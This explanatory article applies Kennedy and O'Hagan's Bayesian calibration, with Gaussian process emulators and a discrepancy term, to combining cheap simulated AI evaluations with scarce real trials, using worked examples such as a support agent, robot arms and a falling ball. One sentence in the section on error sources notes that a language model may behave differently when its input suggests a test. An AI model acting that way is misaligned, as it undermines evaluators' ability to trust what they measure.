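# Combining simulated and real-world AI evaluations in one regression: does it improve uncertainty estimates?

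## Simulated evaluations, real trials and the sources of error in a score

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system performs some task. Developers run many evaluations in simulation. For example, the program that controls a robot, which roboticists call its policy, moves an arm in a physics simulator, or a customer-support agent built on a language model talks to a second language model that plays the customer. Simulated evaluations cost little, and a developer can repeat them thousands of times. A real trial tests the same system where people will use it, with real hardware or real customers, and real trials are scarce. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) reports that studies of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and it calls hardware tests the gold standard and simulation an imperfect proxy.

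Engineers faced the same imbalance long before AI. Many of their computer models are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. An experiment on the real object usually costs far more than a run of the computer model, and its readings vary a little when someone repeats it. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a Bayesian method that fits one statistical model to both kinds of data. Whether such a joint regression can also work for AI is an open question. In practice, a team has many cheap simulated tests and a few real ones, and it wants to estimate the mean success rate in real use with a reliable interval.

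### The number a team wants

In an invented example, a company has built a support agent and wants to know how often it will succeed with customers. The agent succeeds if it resolves the problem without handing the customer to a human and the customer does not come back within seven days, a definition taken from an example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026). The agent succeeded in 70 of 100 real conversations, which the company picked at random from its traffic, and in 80% of 2,000 simulated conversations. Simulated customers cannot come back later, so a language model reads each simulated transcript and judges whether the agent solved the problem. The 100 real cases also have simulated counterparts, which makes them paired trials.

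The target quantity is the mean success rate over all the conversations that real customers will bring. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed questions of one test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate of generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

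For the support agent, benchmark accuracy would be the success rate on these 2,000 scripts, and generalized accuracy would be the rate on all the scripts the simulator could produce. Neither is the success rate with real customers. A score also depends on how success is defined. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that 90% success with retries is a different result from 90% at the first attempt. If the simulator lets the agent try again where a real customer would give up, the simulated and real scores measure different things.

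### Where a score goes wrong

Part of the error comes from the choice of test cases. Some customers bring easy problems and some bring hard ones, and a sample of 100 may hold too many of either. Another part is run-to-run noise: the same agent, given the same case twice, may succeed once and fail once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. The variance of a single result equals the variance of the success rates across cases plus the average variance between runs of the same case. If a team tests *n* cases and runs each one *k* times, and all the runs are independent, the variance of the average score is

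V(cases)/*n* + V(runs)/(*n* × *k*).

Raising *n* shrinks both terms, while raising *k* shrinks only the second. A team that can generate fresh simulated cases at will can therefore reduce both errors to close to zero.

Two benchmarks with the same average score can differ in where their error comes from. NIST compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about small tables of data, and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the table task gave more consistent results on any single problem but varied more from one problem to the next. Repeating each item would therefore reduce error more on the logic task, and adding items would reduce it more on the table task.

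Grading error has a random part and a systematic part. If a judge errs equally often in both directions, its errors average out over many tasks, but a judge that accepts too many polite non-answers raises the score in every batch. Schultzberg notes that adding tasks then makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. If the judge is less accurate on one version of a system than on another, the bias can reverse the apparent effect of a change. These errors can be large. Gao and colleagues describe a model trained to judge task success from video. On first-person footage, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) fell from 99% on its training data to 62% on test data.

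Significance tests on an LLM judge's scores can give false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that apply such tests directly to the scores. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest where agreement was "almost perfect", probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so a small consistent bias appears as a significant difference.

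The last source of error is the systematic gap between test and use, which statisticians call the discrepancy. Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, or describe their problems more clearly. A physics simulator may get contact wrong, and Gao and colleagues mention wet and transparent objects as hard cases. The tested system can contribute to the gap too, since a language model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Leaving the random part of the grading aside, the simulated score is then a sum:

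simulated score = real success rate + gap + average grading error + random error.

Running more simulated conversations reduces the random error but doesn't change the gap or the average grading error, because the same simulator produces every new conversation and the same judge grades it.

### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the study with new samples. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent trials, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 0.046 for the 100 real conversations and 0.009 for the 2,000 simulated ones. The company would need about 2,600 real conversations to match the precision of its simulated score.

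The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.61 to 0.79 for the real conversations. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and the prior, which is a distribution expressing what the analyst believed beforehand. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain the true rate, and it can be checked for both kinds of interval.

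The 95% intervals that many evaluators use contain the true success rate less than 95% of the time when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates at random and generated 200 artificial data sets from each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples. When a system passes every test, the formula fails because the standard error becomes zero and the interval shrinks to a point. For 20 successes in 20 trials, Gao and colleagues give an exact lower limit of 83.2%.

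Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula for proportions) or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 70 successes in 100 trials, both intervals run from about 0.60 to 0.78. The correction is worth making, but it is small compared with the error that a gap between simulated and real results can cause.

Coverage also depends on which true value the interval is meant to contain. Suppose the support agent's real success rate is exactly 0.70 and its simulated rate is exactly 0.80. The table shows the interval that a typical batch of simulated conversations would give. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which shows how far the simulated score would usually be from the real rate. It equals √(gap² + standard error²), where the gap includes the judge's average error.

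| Simulated conversations | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Error as an estimate of the real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.108 |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.100 |
| 200,000 | 0.0009 | 0.798 to 0.802 | 0.100 |

The typical interval from 20 conversations is wide enough to contain the real rate of 0.70, but the typical interval from 100 or more is not. All of these intervals contain the simulated rate about as often as they should, but those from the larger batches almost never contain the real one.

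By the same arithmetic, unlimited simulated conversations on their own estimate the real rate about as accurately as 21 real conversations if the gap is 10 points, 84 if it is 5 points, and 525 if it is 2 points. The company cannot tell from simulation alone how large the gap is.

The company can use the real conversations to estimate the gap between simulated and real scores, within limits. The observed gap is 10 points, but if the company treats the two sets of conversations as separate samples, the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about 1 point to 19. Comparing the simulated and real results for each case may narrow this interval. Wang shows the effect of pairing with two language models on a programming benchmark of 164 questions. If the models answer different questions, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. If they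 answer the same questions, the threshold drops to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing the support agent's 100 cases could reduce the uncertainty in a similar way, provided that the cases that fail in simulation tend to be the ones that fail in reality.

### How many real trials are enough

A team could avoid the problem by running enough real trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each system. This assumes a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

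Robotics studies usually run far fewer trials than a precise success rate requires. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on physical robots, gives 10 to 20 attempts as the norm and calculates that estimating a single success rate to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 380. With ten attempts, the margin is around 30 points when the true rate is near one half, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. Precision grows with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the margin takes four times as many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, settles on about 100 real attempts per condition, which reduces the margin to ten points. It also quotes a robotics team's warning that many papers in the field may be "measuring statistical noise".

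Careful design can eliminate some of these trials. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that stops as soon as there is enough evidence, and it needed up to 70% fewer trials than a standard test with a fixed sample size. However, their test only shows which of two policies is better, so a company that wants to know how often its agent will succeed still has to estimate that separately.

All these counts assume that the trials are independent and representative. Robot trials that share a setup or an operator tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them may carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent trials. Deployed chat systems also have a selection problem, because the conversations that reach a human grader are often the ones that drew a complaint or a flag. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the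 effect of selection on a collection of conversations in which users had rated every response. When the graded sample was not random, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. The invented company picked its 100 conversations at random because a sample drawn from complaints would itself have needed correcting.

### Current advice on error bars

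Evaluators still leave much of this out. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under its guidance, evaluators should report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, run several trials per test item, and use power analysis, the kind of calculation behind the figure of 356, to choose the number of items. They should also check automated judges against human judgments on a representative sample.

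To narrow the gap between test and use, the network recommends that tests match the conditions of use as far as is practical, including the style of interaction and the complexity of the tasks. This is sensible, but a company that follows the advice still does not know how large a gap remains, and an ordinary error bar does not account for it.

NIST's guidance recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that gives each question its own difficulty and each system its own ability. On 22 language models and three benchmarks, this regression gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. A regression that combines simulated and real trials can likewise give narrower intervals by assuming more, but the few real trials have to support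 its assumptions about the gap between simulation and reality.

### Three ways to use both kinds of data

The joint regression treats the gap between simulated and real results as an unknown quantity that may vary with the test conditions. It estimates this gap from the real results and includes the remaining uncertainty in the final interval. A second approach corrects the average. For example, *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a few expensive ratings to remove the bias from many cheap ones. A third approach makes the simulation as realistic as possible, then checks its forecasts against what happens after release.

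## How Kennedy and O'Hagan combine computer runs with measurements

*Bayesian calibration of computer models* (Vaidyanathan, 2014), a set of lecture slides on Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, gives the example of a new drug. A computer model predicts the drug's concentration in the blood using the rates at which the drug moves between parts of the body. Nobody knows these rates, called tuning parameters, in advance, so researchers infer them from measurements on patients. The researchers choose the test conditions, which are the size and frequency of the tablets.

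Traditionally, researchers adjusted the tuning parameters until the model matched the measurements as closely as possible, then used those values for prediction. In a passage reproduced in UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, Kennedy and O'Hagan objected that this "plug-in" prediction treats the estimated values as if they were known. Their method, presented in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), improves on this by including the remaining uncertainty about the tuning parameters in its predictions and correcting for model errors that persist even at the best-fitting values.

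### The equation

The method rests on one equation:

measurement = simulator at the best tuning value + discrepancy + measurement noise

or, in symbols,

*y*(*x*) = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*.

Here *x* stands for the test conditions, *θ* for the best tuning value, *η* for the simulator, *δ* for the discrepancy and *ε* for normally distributed noise with mean zero. The original version also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown scale factor, which many later versions fix at 1.

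Kennedy and O'Hagan define the discrepancy as the difference between the real system's average behaviour and the simulator's output at the true tuning value. If the real system varies from one occasion to the next, the noise term includes that variation. The method therefore allows the real system to be random but requires the simulator to be deterministic.

Tuning alone often can't remove the discrepancy. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives the example of a ball moving through air and a computer model that omits drag. No choice of initial speed and gravity makes the model match the ball's whole path.

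A deterministic simulator has no variation of its own, so the analyst has to work out where errors could come from. *Challenges in Computer Experiments* (Wilkinson, 2010) lists four types of uncertainty, each corresponding to a term in the equation. Observation error is *ε*, model error is *δ*, and parameter uncertainty concerns *θ*. Code uncertainty concerns *η*, because the analyst does not know what the simulator would produce at inputs that nobody has run.

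### Gaussian processes and emulators

Code uncertainty matters when a simulator is slow. The sampling procedure described below needs the simulator's output at thousands of tuning values, but a team may have time for only a few dozen runs. The team therefore fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator that gives a probability distribution for the output at any input.

Probabilities can describe a person's uncertainty about the output of a deterministic program. Hankin (2005), in *Introducing BACCO, an R Bundle for Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Output*, suggests imagining someone at a terminal, waiting for a run to finish. The code and its inputs already determine the answer, but the person doesn't know it yet. If an earlier run used nearly the same inputs, that person can make a good guess.

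A Gaussian process lets us calculate this guess. A normal distribution describes one uncertain number by its mean and variance. A multivariate normal distribution describes several uncertain numbers by their means, their variances, and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two numbers vary together. A Gaussian process describes an uncertain function by giving its values at any finite set of inputs a multivariate normal distribution.

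The analyst chooses a rule for the covariances. A common one, for a single input, is

covariance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′) = *s*² × exp(−*b*(*x* − *x*′)²),

where *s*² is the variance of the function's value at any one input and *b* controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Nearby inputs then have similar outputs, and distant ones are almost unrelated. A small *b* describes a smooth function, and a large *b* describes a rough one.

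Suppose the function has mean 0 and variance 1 before any run, and one run gives an output of 2. At a new input whose output has correlation *r* with that run, the rules for normal distributions give a mean of 2*r* and a variance of 1 − *r*². The table compares this prediction with one that treats the run as a noisy reading with noise variance 0.25.

| Correlation with the run | Exact run: mean and standard deviation | Noisy run: mean and standard deviation |
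| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (same input) | 2.00, 0 | 1.60, 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.80, 0.44 | 1.44, 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.89 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The method assumes that the simulator is deterministic, so the emulator has no noise term and returns 2 with no uncertainty at the input where the run took place. Hankin proves that, for any number of runs, the emulator passes through every one of them with zero variance. The table's last column would be wrong for a deterministic simulator, because a second run at the same input would give exactly 2 again. Higdon, Kennedy and colleagues note in *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* that the emulator needs an extra error term for simulators with random output.

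*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) sets two requirements for an emulator. It should reproduce the known runs exactly, and it should give plausible values with realistic uncertainty between them. An ordinary regression line fails the first requirement, and a high-order polynomial that passes through every run fails the second.

An emulator can save many runs. O'Hagan illustrates this by estimating the average of *x* + 3 sin(*x*/2) when *x* is normally distributed. Averaging three randomly chosen runs would give a standard error of 0.657. An emulator built from three runs gives a standard deviation of 0.051, and random sampling would need about 500 runs to match it. The emulator does better because the function is smooth, so each run also gives information about the outputs at nearby inputs.

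The same technique works on some large simulators. Hankin applied it to a climate model that takes 12 to 24 hours per run. An emulator built from 27 runs made each prediction in about a tenth of a second, and its predictions of global air temperature for the remaining runs were off by about 0.1°C.

The smoothness assumption fails for simulators with switches that make the output jump, because the emulator smooths these jumps away. Even when the simulator is smooth, the analyst has to estimate the degree of smoothness from the runs. If the estimate is too high, the emulator's intervals are too narrow. O'Hagan's check is to run the simulator at new inputs and see whether the outputs fall within the emulator's intervals as often as they should.

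### A prior for the discrepancy

The discrepancy is a second unknown function, so Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior too. The discrepancy depends on the test conditions *x* but not on the tuning parameter. In the simplest version the prior has a mean of zero, so it does not assume that the simulator runs high or low. The prior's variance describes how large the discrepancy could be, and its smoothness describes how quickly the discrepancy could change from one test condition to another.

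Higdon and colleagues choose a prior that favours a flat discrepancy slightly more than a flat simulator. They show the effect on an invented example with three measurements and 20 simulator runs, in which no tuning value makes the simulator fit the measurements. The estimated discrepancy is large but smooth, so the real curve's level is determined mostly by the measurements and its shape mostly by the runs. The predictions therefore have fairly narrow intervals even though the simulator is far off.

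### Fitting both kinds of data at once

The joint fit stacks all the simulator outputs and measurements into one list, *z*. Both unknown functions are Gaussian processes and the noise is normal, so *z* has a multivariate normal distribution for any given *θ*. The analyst needs a covariance for each pair of entries. In the table, *C* is the covariance rule for the simulator, *D* is the rule for the discrepancy, and *t* is the tuning value for a particular run.

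| Pair of entries | Covariance |
| --- | --- |
| Run at (*x*, *t*) and run at (*x*′, *t*′) | *C* between (*x*, *t*) and (*x*′, *t*′) |
| Run at (*x*, *t*) and measurement at *x*′ | *C* between (*x*, *t*) and (*x*′, *θ*) |
| Measurement at *x* and measurement at *x*′ | *C* between (*x*, *θ*) and (*x*′, *θ*), plus *D* between *x* and *x*′ |
| Measurement with itself | As above, plus the noise variance |

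Only the measurements have a discrepancy term and a noise variance. Even a run's covariance with itself includes no noise variance, because Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the computer code as deterministic. In practice, software adds a tiny number to that covariance to keep the matrix arithmetic stable.

The second row links the two kinds of data. A measurement counts as if it came from a simulator run at the unknown setting *θ*, with the discrepancy and noise added on top. If a proposed *θ* is good, the measurements agree with the nearby runs, apart from a discrepancy and noise of plausible size. If it is bad, the list *z* becomes improbable. The log-likelihood of *θ* expresses this as

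−½ log|*V*(*θ*)| − ½ *z*ᵀ*V*(*θ*)⁻¹*z* + a constant,

where *V*(*θ*) is the matrix of all the covariances, |*V*(*θ*)| is its determinant, and *z* is measured from its expected level.

The aim is the posterior distribution of *θ*, which is proportional to the likelihood multiplied by the prior. There is usually no formula for it, so the analyst draws samples with the Metropolis algorithm:

1. Start at some value of *θ*, such as the best-fitting one.
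2. Propose a new value at random from a symmetric distribution around the current one.
3. Rebuild the parts of the covariance matrix that involve *θ*, and compute the likelihood times the prior at the new value.
4. Divide the result by the same product at the current value. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new value. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
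5. Repeat thousands of times and discard the early draws, which still depend on the starting point.

The remaining draws approximate the posterior. To predict a new measurement, the analyst adds it to the list *z* and, for each draw of *θ*, works out its normal distribution given everything else. Averaging these distributions gives a prediction that includes the uncertainty about *θ*.

The covariance rules have unknown settings, including the variances and the degrees of smoothness. Vaidyanathan writes that Kennedy and O'Hagan first use the simulator runs to estimate the emulator's covariance, then use the measurements to estimate the scale factor, the noise variance and the discrepancy's covariance. They keep these estimates fixed while they infer *θ*, so the final interval leaves out the uncertainty about them. Higdon and colleagues sample these settings along with *θ*, which takes more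 computation but includes that uncertainty.

If the simulator is fast enough, the analyst can run it at every proposed *θ* and skip the emulator. Kennedy and O'Hagan did this for a 1993 accident at a chemical plant near Tomsk, Russia, which released radioactive ruthenium. Their simulator was a quickly computed formula for how a plume spreads, with two tuning parameters: the amount of ruthenium released and the speed at which it settled. They fitted the model to between 10 and 25 of the 695 ground measurements and checked its predictions against 670 others.

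### Fitting the emulator to simulator data alone

In the joint fit, the measurements influence both the emulator and the discrepancy. This uses all the information, but it can distort the emulator. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes cases, found by Liu, Bayarri and Berger, in which the measurements made the emulator match the simulator less well. A poor emulator can still fit the measurements well when combined with an odd tuning value and a large discrepancy.

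Liu and colleagues proposed a modular fit, in which the emulator is fitted only to simulator data. The chapter turns this into a simple procedure, in which the analyst fits the emulator to the runs and then keeps it fixed. For each candidate *θ*, the analyst subtracts the emulator's predictions from the measurements and fits a Gaussian process to what remains, which is discrepancy plus noise. The analyst then chooses the *θ* that maximizes the likelihood of these remainders times the prior, and refits the discrepancy at that value.

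The modular fit also takes less computing time. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so two separate matrices take less work than one large one. But the measurements can no longer improve the emulator, which matters most when the simulator is so slow that the team has very few runs.

### A falling ball

*Calibration and Sensitivity* applies the method to a small experiment in which Derek Bingham and Jason Loeppky timed the fall of wiffle balls, which are light plastic balls full of holes. They made 63 drops, three from each of 21 heights, with no heights between 2 and 2.5 metres.

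The simulator is the textbook formula for the time an object takes to fall from height *h*,

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The example treats *g* as an unknown tuning parameter between 6 and 14 metres per second squared, although its true value is about 9.8. The formula leaves out air resistance, which matters a great deal for a light ball with holes. The emulator used 21 runs of the formula at different combinations of height and gravity.

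The modular fit put *g* at 7.39, about a quarter below its true value. Weaker gravity makes the simulated ball fall more slowly, so the fitted *g* partly reflects air resistance. But the fitted simulator slows the ball too much, predicting longer fall times than Bingham and Loeppky measured. From 2 metres, the formula gives 0.64 seconds with the true gravity and 0.74 with the fitted value.

The fitted discrepancy is mostly negative, even though air resistance lengthens the fall, because it subtracts the excess time added by the low value of *g*. It is furthest from zero at middle heights and close to zero at the lowest and highest. The procedure looks for the *θ* whose discrepancy is easiest to describe with a smooth curve, which need not be the smallest discrepancy. Neither the fitted *g* nor the fitted discrepancy has a clear physical meaning by itself, but together they can still predict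 well.

The discrepancy also includes any other systematic difference between the formula and the measurements. If the person with the stopwatch always reacted a little late, the fit would count that delay as part of the discrepancy. The three drops from each height help to separate the discrepancy from noise, because only noise can make drops from the same height differ.

For a new drop, the prediction is the emulator's mean plus the mean discrepancy. Its variance is

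emulator variance + discrepancy variance + noise variance,

and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side. In this example the emulator variance is very small, because 21 runs are plenty for such a smooth formula. An interval for the average fall time at a given height would leave out the noise variance. The modular interval also leaves out the uncertainty about *g*, which it holds at 7.39.

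For comparison, the chapter fits a Gaussian process to the 63 measurements alone. The curve wiggles, and its interval widens between 2 and 2.5 metres, where there are no data. With the simulator included, the curve is smoother and the interval stays narrow across this range. The simulator supplies the shape of the curve where measurements are missing. However, without ball drops from those heights, the narrow interval can't be checked.

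The chapter tests the predictions elsewhere by leaving out one drop at a time and predicting it from the other 62. It compares the full model with one that has no discrepancy, whose best *g* was 8.21. Two drops fell outside their 90% intervals with the discrepancy, and six did without it. About six of 63 drops should fall outside 90% intervals, so by coverage alone the simpler model did well and the full model's intervals were, if anything, too wide.

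The full model, which includes the discrepancy, scored 4.187 on a measure that rewards both accuracy and narrow intervals, compared with 3.981 without the discrepancy. It therefore gave the observed times about 11% more probability density on average. The gain is modest, and the test was easy because two other drops from the same height always remained in the data.

The chapter then runs the Metropolis sampler on the same data, with the covariance settings held fixed and a broad prior for *g* between 0 and 22. After 10,000 draws, the posterior for *g* was only slightly more concentrated than the prior. A flexible discrepancy could compensate for almost any reasonable value of *g*, so the 63 measurements did little to narrow it down.

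How much the simulator helps depends on how the discrepancy behaves. Higdon and colleagues applied the method to spot welding, in which an electric current joins two metal sheets. They had 120 measurements of weld diameter, ten at each of 12 settings, and 47 simulator runs. The discrepancy was large and changed sign between 1-millimetre and 2-millimetre sheets. Because it varied so much, the predictions became uncertain away from the measured settings. The change of sign also suggested that the simulator handled sheet thickness badly.

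### A cheap code and an expensive one

A year before the calibration paper, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, had published a related method for combining two simulators. Many codes come in a slow, detailed version and a fast, approximate one. The method predicts the slow version from many runs of the fast one and a few of its own, and their example used two versions of an oil-reservoir simulator. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each level of detail from the level below:

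expensive code(*x*) = *ρ* × cheap code(*x*) + difference(*x*).

The scale factor *ρ* is the expected change in the slow code's output for each unit of change in the fast code's output. If *ρ* is 0.9, an increase of 10 in the fast code's output raises the prediction by 9. The difference between the slow code's output and *ρ* times the fast code's output is a Gaussian process, independent of the fast code. If the two codes are unrelated, *ρ* is close to zero and the prediction depends only on the slow code's runs.

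The formula makes the strong assumption that once the analyst has the fast code's output at one input, fast runs at other inputs carry no further information about the slow code's output at that input. Those other runs help only where the fast code has not run, or in estimating *ρ*.

Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, describes the method as a case of co-kriging, which predicts one quantity with the help of a related one. He extends it to more levels, each built on the one below. In the 2000 model, both codes are deterministic, so the prediction equals the slow code's output at every input where that code was run. The 2001 calibration model keeps the same structure but replaces the slow code with the real process and adds measurement noise and a tuning parameter.

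### One regression for experts, codes and measurements

*Integrated Analysis of Computer and Physical Experiments* (Reese, Wilson and colleagues, 2004) combines sources without a Gaussian process. It assumes that one linear regression describes the real system and that every source provides information about its coefficients. A physical measurement equals the regression line plus noise with variance *σ*². A computer run equals the same line plus a bias and scatter with variance *σ*²/*k*, where *k* is a separate unknown for each run. Expert opinions have their own biases and variances.

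The fit has three stages. The first updates vague priors with the expert opinions. The result becomes the prior for the computer runs, and the result of that stage becomes the prior for the physical data. Each expert gives an expected value, a quantile (a value the response should stay below with a stated probability) and the number of physical measurements the opinion is worth. The variances allow for overconfidence, since an expert may expect 90% of results to fall below a value when only 60% do.

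The weight given to a computer run depends on what the analyst believes about its bias. A run counts as a full physical measurement if the analyst knows the bias exactly, but as only a tiny fraction of one if the prior for the bias is extremely vague.

In a preprint from 2000, Reese and colleagues apply the model to a machine that coats food particles while a stream of air keeps them afloat. They had measurements of the outlet air temperature at 28 settings and predictions from three computer models at the same settings. The table compares intervals from the measurements alone with intervals that also use the three computer models.

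| Regression coefficient | Physical data alone | With the three codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inlet air temperature | 8.84 to 10.10 | 9.44 to 10.13 |
| Coating flow rate | −5.53 to −4.27 | −5.15 to −4.48 |
| Air velocity | 3.57 to 4.29 | 3.56 to 3.96 |
| Flow rate × velocity | 1.08 to 1.77 | 1.17 to 1.53 |

The intervals shrink by a little under half, but Reese and colleagues did not check them against held-out measurements. Another reason for caution is that, in their data, the simplest code's error depended on the conditions. Its predicted temperatures were 3.0°C too high on average, but at nearly the same coating flow they were 2.0°C too high with inlet air at 50°C and 3.8°C too high at 90°C.

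The biases in this model vary randomly from run to run, regardless of the test conditions. If the error does change with the conditions, it can therefore distort the shared coefficients. The estimated coefficient for air temperature did rise, from 9.47 to 9.79, when the computer runs were added. Reese and colleagues note that the model could include more general biases. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy function already allows the error to change with the test conditions.

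### Why scatter around the line is not noise

The regression gives computer runs a variance even though many codes are deterministic. Reese and colleagues explain that this variability "occurs relative to the assumed model". It is lack of fit, meaning that the runs deviate from the regression line because the line has the wrong shape.

For example, with *g* at 9.8, the falling-ball formula gives times of 0.452, 0.639, 0.782 and 0.904 seconds from 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres. These points differ from the best-fitting straight line by −0.018, +0.020, +0.013 and −0.015 seconds. A standard regression program would report a noise level of 0.024 seconds, even though there is no noise. The differences follow a pattern because the formula gives a curve, which lies above the line in the middle and below it at both ends.

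Treating these misses as noise makes the uncertainty estimates too small when someone adds runs. Suppose an analyst repeats each of the four runs 100 times and enters all 400 results as independent observations. Every repeat is identical, so the line stays the same, but the reported standard error for its slope becomes 14 times smaller. At 2.5 metres, the 95% interval for the average output is 0.694 ± 0.002 seconds, which excludes the formula's actual output of 0.714 seconds.

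Averaging repeated physical drops reduces the error, because each drop brings a new one. With a deterministic code, however, the analyst learns only from runs at new inputs, and only if the model is flexible enough to follow the curve. A Gaussian process emulator is flexible enough, and it would return the four known times exactly and be uncertain only at heights where the code has not run.

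## The case for using the joint regression on AI evaluations

Every term in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation has a counterpart in an AI evaluation. The table compares the falling-ball experiment with the invented support agent and a robot arm.

| Term | Falling ball | Support agent | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test conditions, *x* | Height of the drop | Task type, difficulty, user group | Task, object, starting position |
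| Simulator, *η* | Formula for the fall time | Success rate with simulated customers | Success rate in a physics simulator |
| Tuning parameter, *θ* | Strength of gravity | Customer's cooperativeness, tool-failure rate, grader strictness | Mass and friction of the objects |
| Discrepancy, *δ* | Effect of air resistance, which the formula omits | Test-to-use gap that remains at the best settings | The same gap for the robot |
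| Noise, *ε* | Stopwatch error | Chance success or failure of one conversation | Chance success or failure of one attempt |

The falling-ball example doesn't match AI evaluations exactly, because its formula replaces the ball, while in most AI evaluations the system under test is real and only its surroundings are artificial. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) divides a self-driving test into six components, such as the road, the other road users and the vehicle's steering and braking, and any of them can be real or simulated. For example, a real car can drive among virtual traffic. The discrepancy then measures how much the artificial parts change the result. It can have either sign, because a simulator may be too easy and hide failures, or may have faults that produce failures that never happen on the road.

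### Which settings to tune

Cooperativeness is a natural parameter to tune in a simulated customer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) warns that a fluent simulated user may cooperate too much, abandon a goal, or fail to provoke the errors that agents make with people. It also distinguishes between whether a simulator's dialogue resembles human dialogue and whether agents get the same results with the simulator as with humans. These two standards rank simulation methods differently. Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach to tuning targets the second standard, because it directly compares simulated results with real ones.

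A wrong simulator setting can cause a large gap between simulated and real results. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) runs the same manipulation tasks in simulation and on a real robot. One control policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Much of the trouble with bins arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot displaced it more easily. An analyst could treat the bin's mass as a tuning parameter and infer it from the real failures, although weighing the bin would be easier. Similarly, the support company can read its tool-failure rate from production logs. Measuring settings directly leaves fewer to infer from scarce real trials.

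Cooperativeness can't be measured directly, so the company would have to invent a scale, say from 0 to 1, and infer the right value. *Calibration and Sensitivity* suggests giving somewhat more prior weight to middle values when little is known about a tuning parameter, which keeps the estimate from concentrating at the ends of the range.

The cooperativeness setting should also describe something the customer brings to the conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) studies simulated users that an evaluator steers with a control variable, such as a persona or an outcome. If the variable describes how the conversation ends, the simulator may learn to associate the label "ends up frustrated" with angry messages, even though a real customer might never have become frustrated with a better agent. The setting has to keep its meaning when the agent changes, because the simulator is meant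 for testing new agents.

### Pass/fail results on the log-odds scale

Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation adds the discrepancy to the simulator's output. This suits temperatures and fall times, but it can push a success rate below 0 or above 1. For example, if the simulated rate is 5% and the gap is −10 percentage points, the predicted real rate is −5%. The usual remedy is to add the discrepancy on the log-odds scale, where a success rate *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because any number on this scale converts back to a rate between 0 and 1. A rate of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.70 becomes 0.85 and 0.80 becomes 1.39.

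The model then has two lines, one for each kind of data:

log-odds of success in simulation = *η*(*x*, *t*)

log-odds of success in reality = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*)

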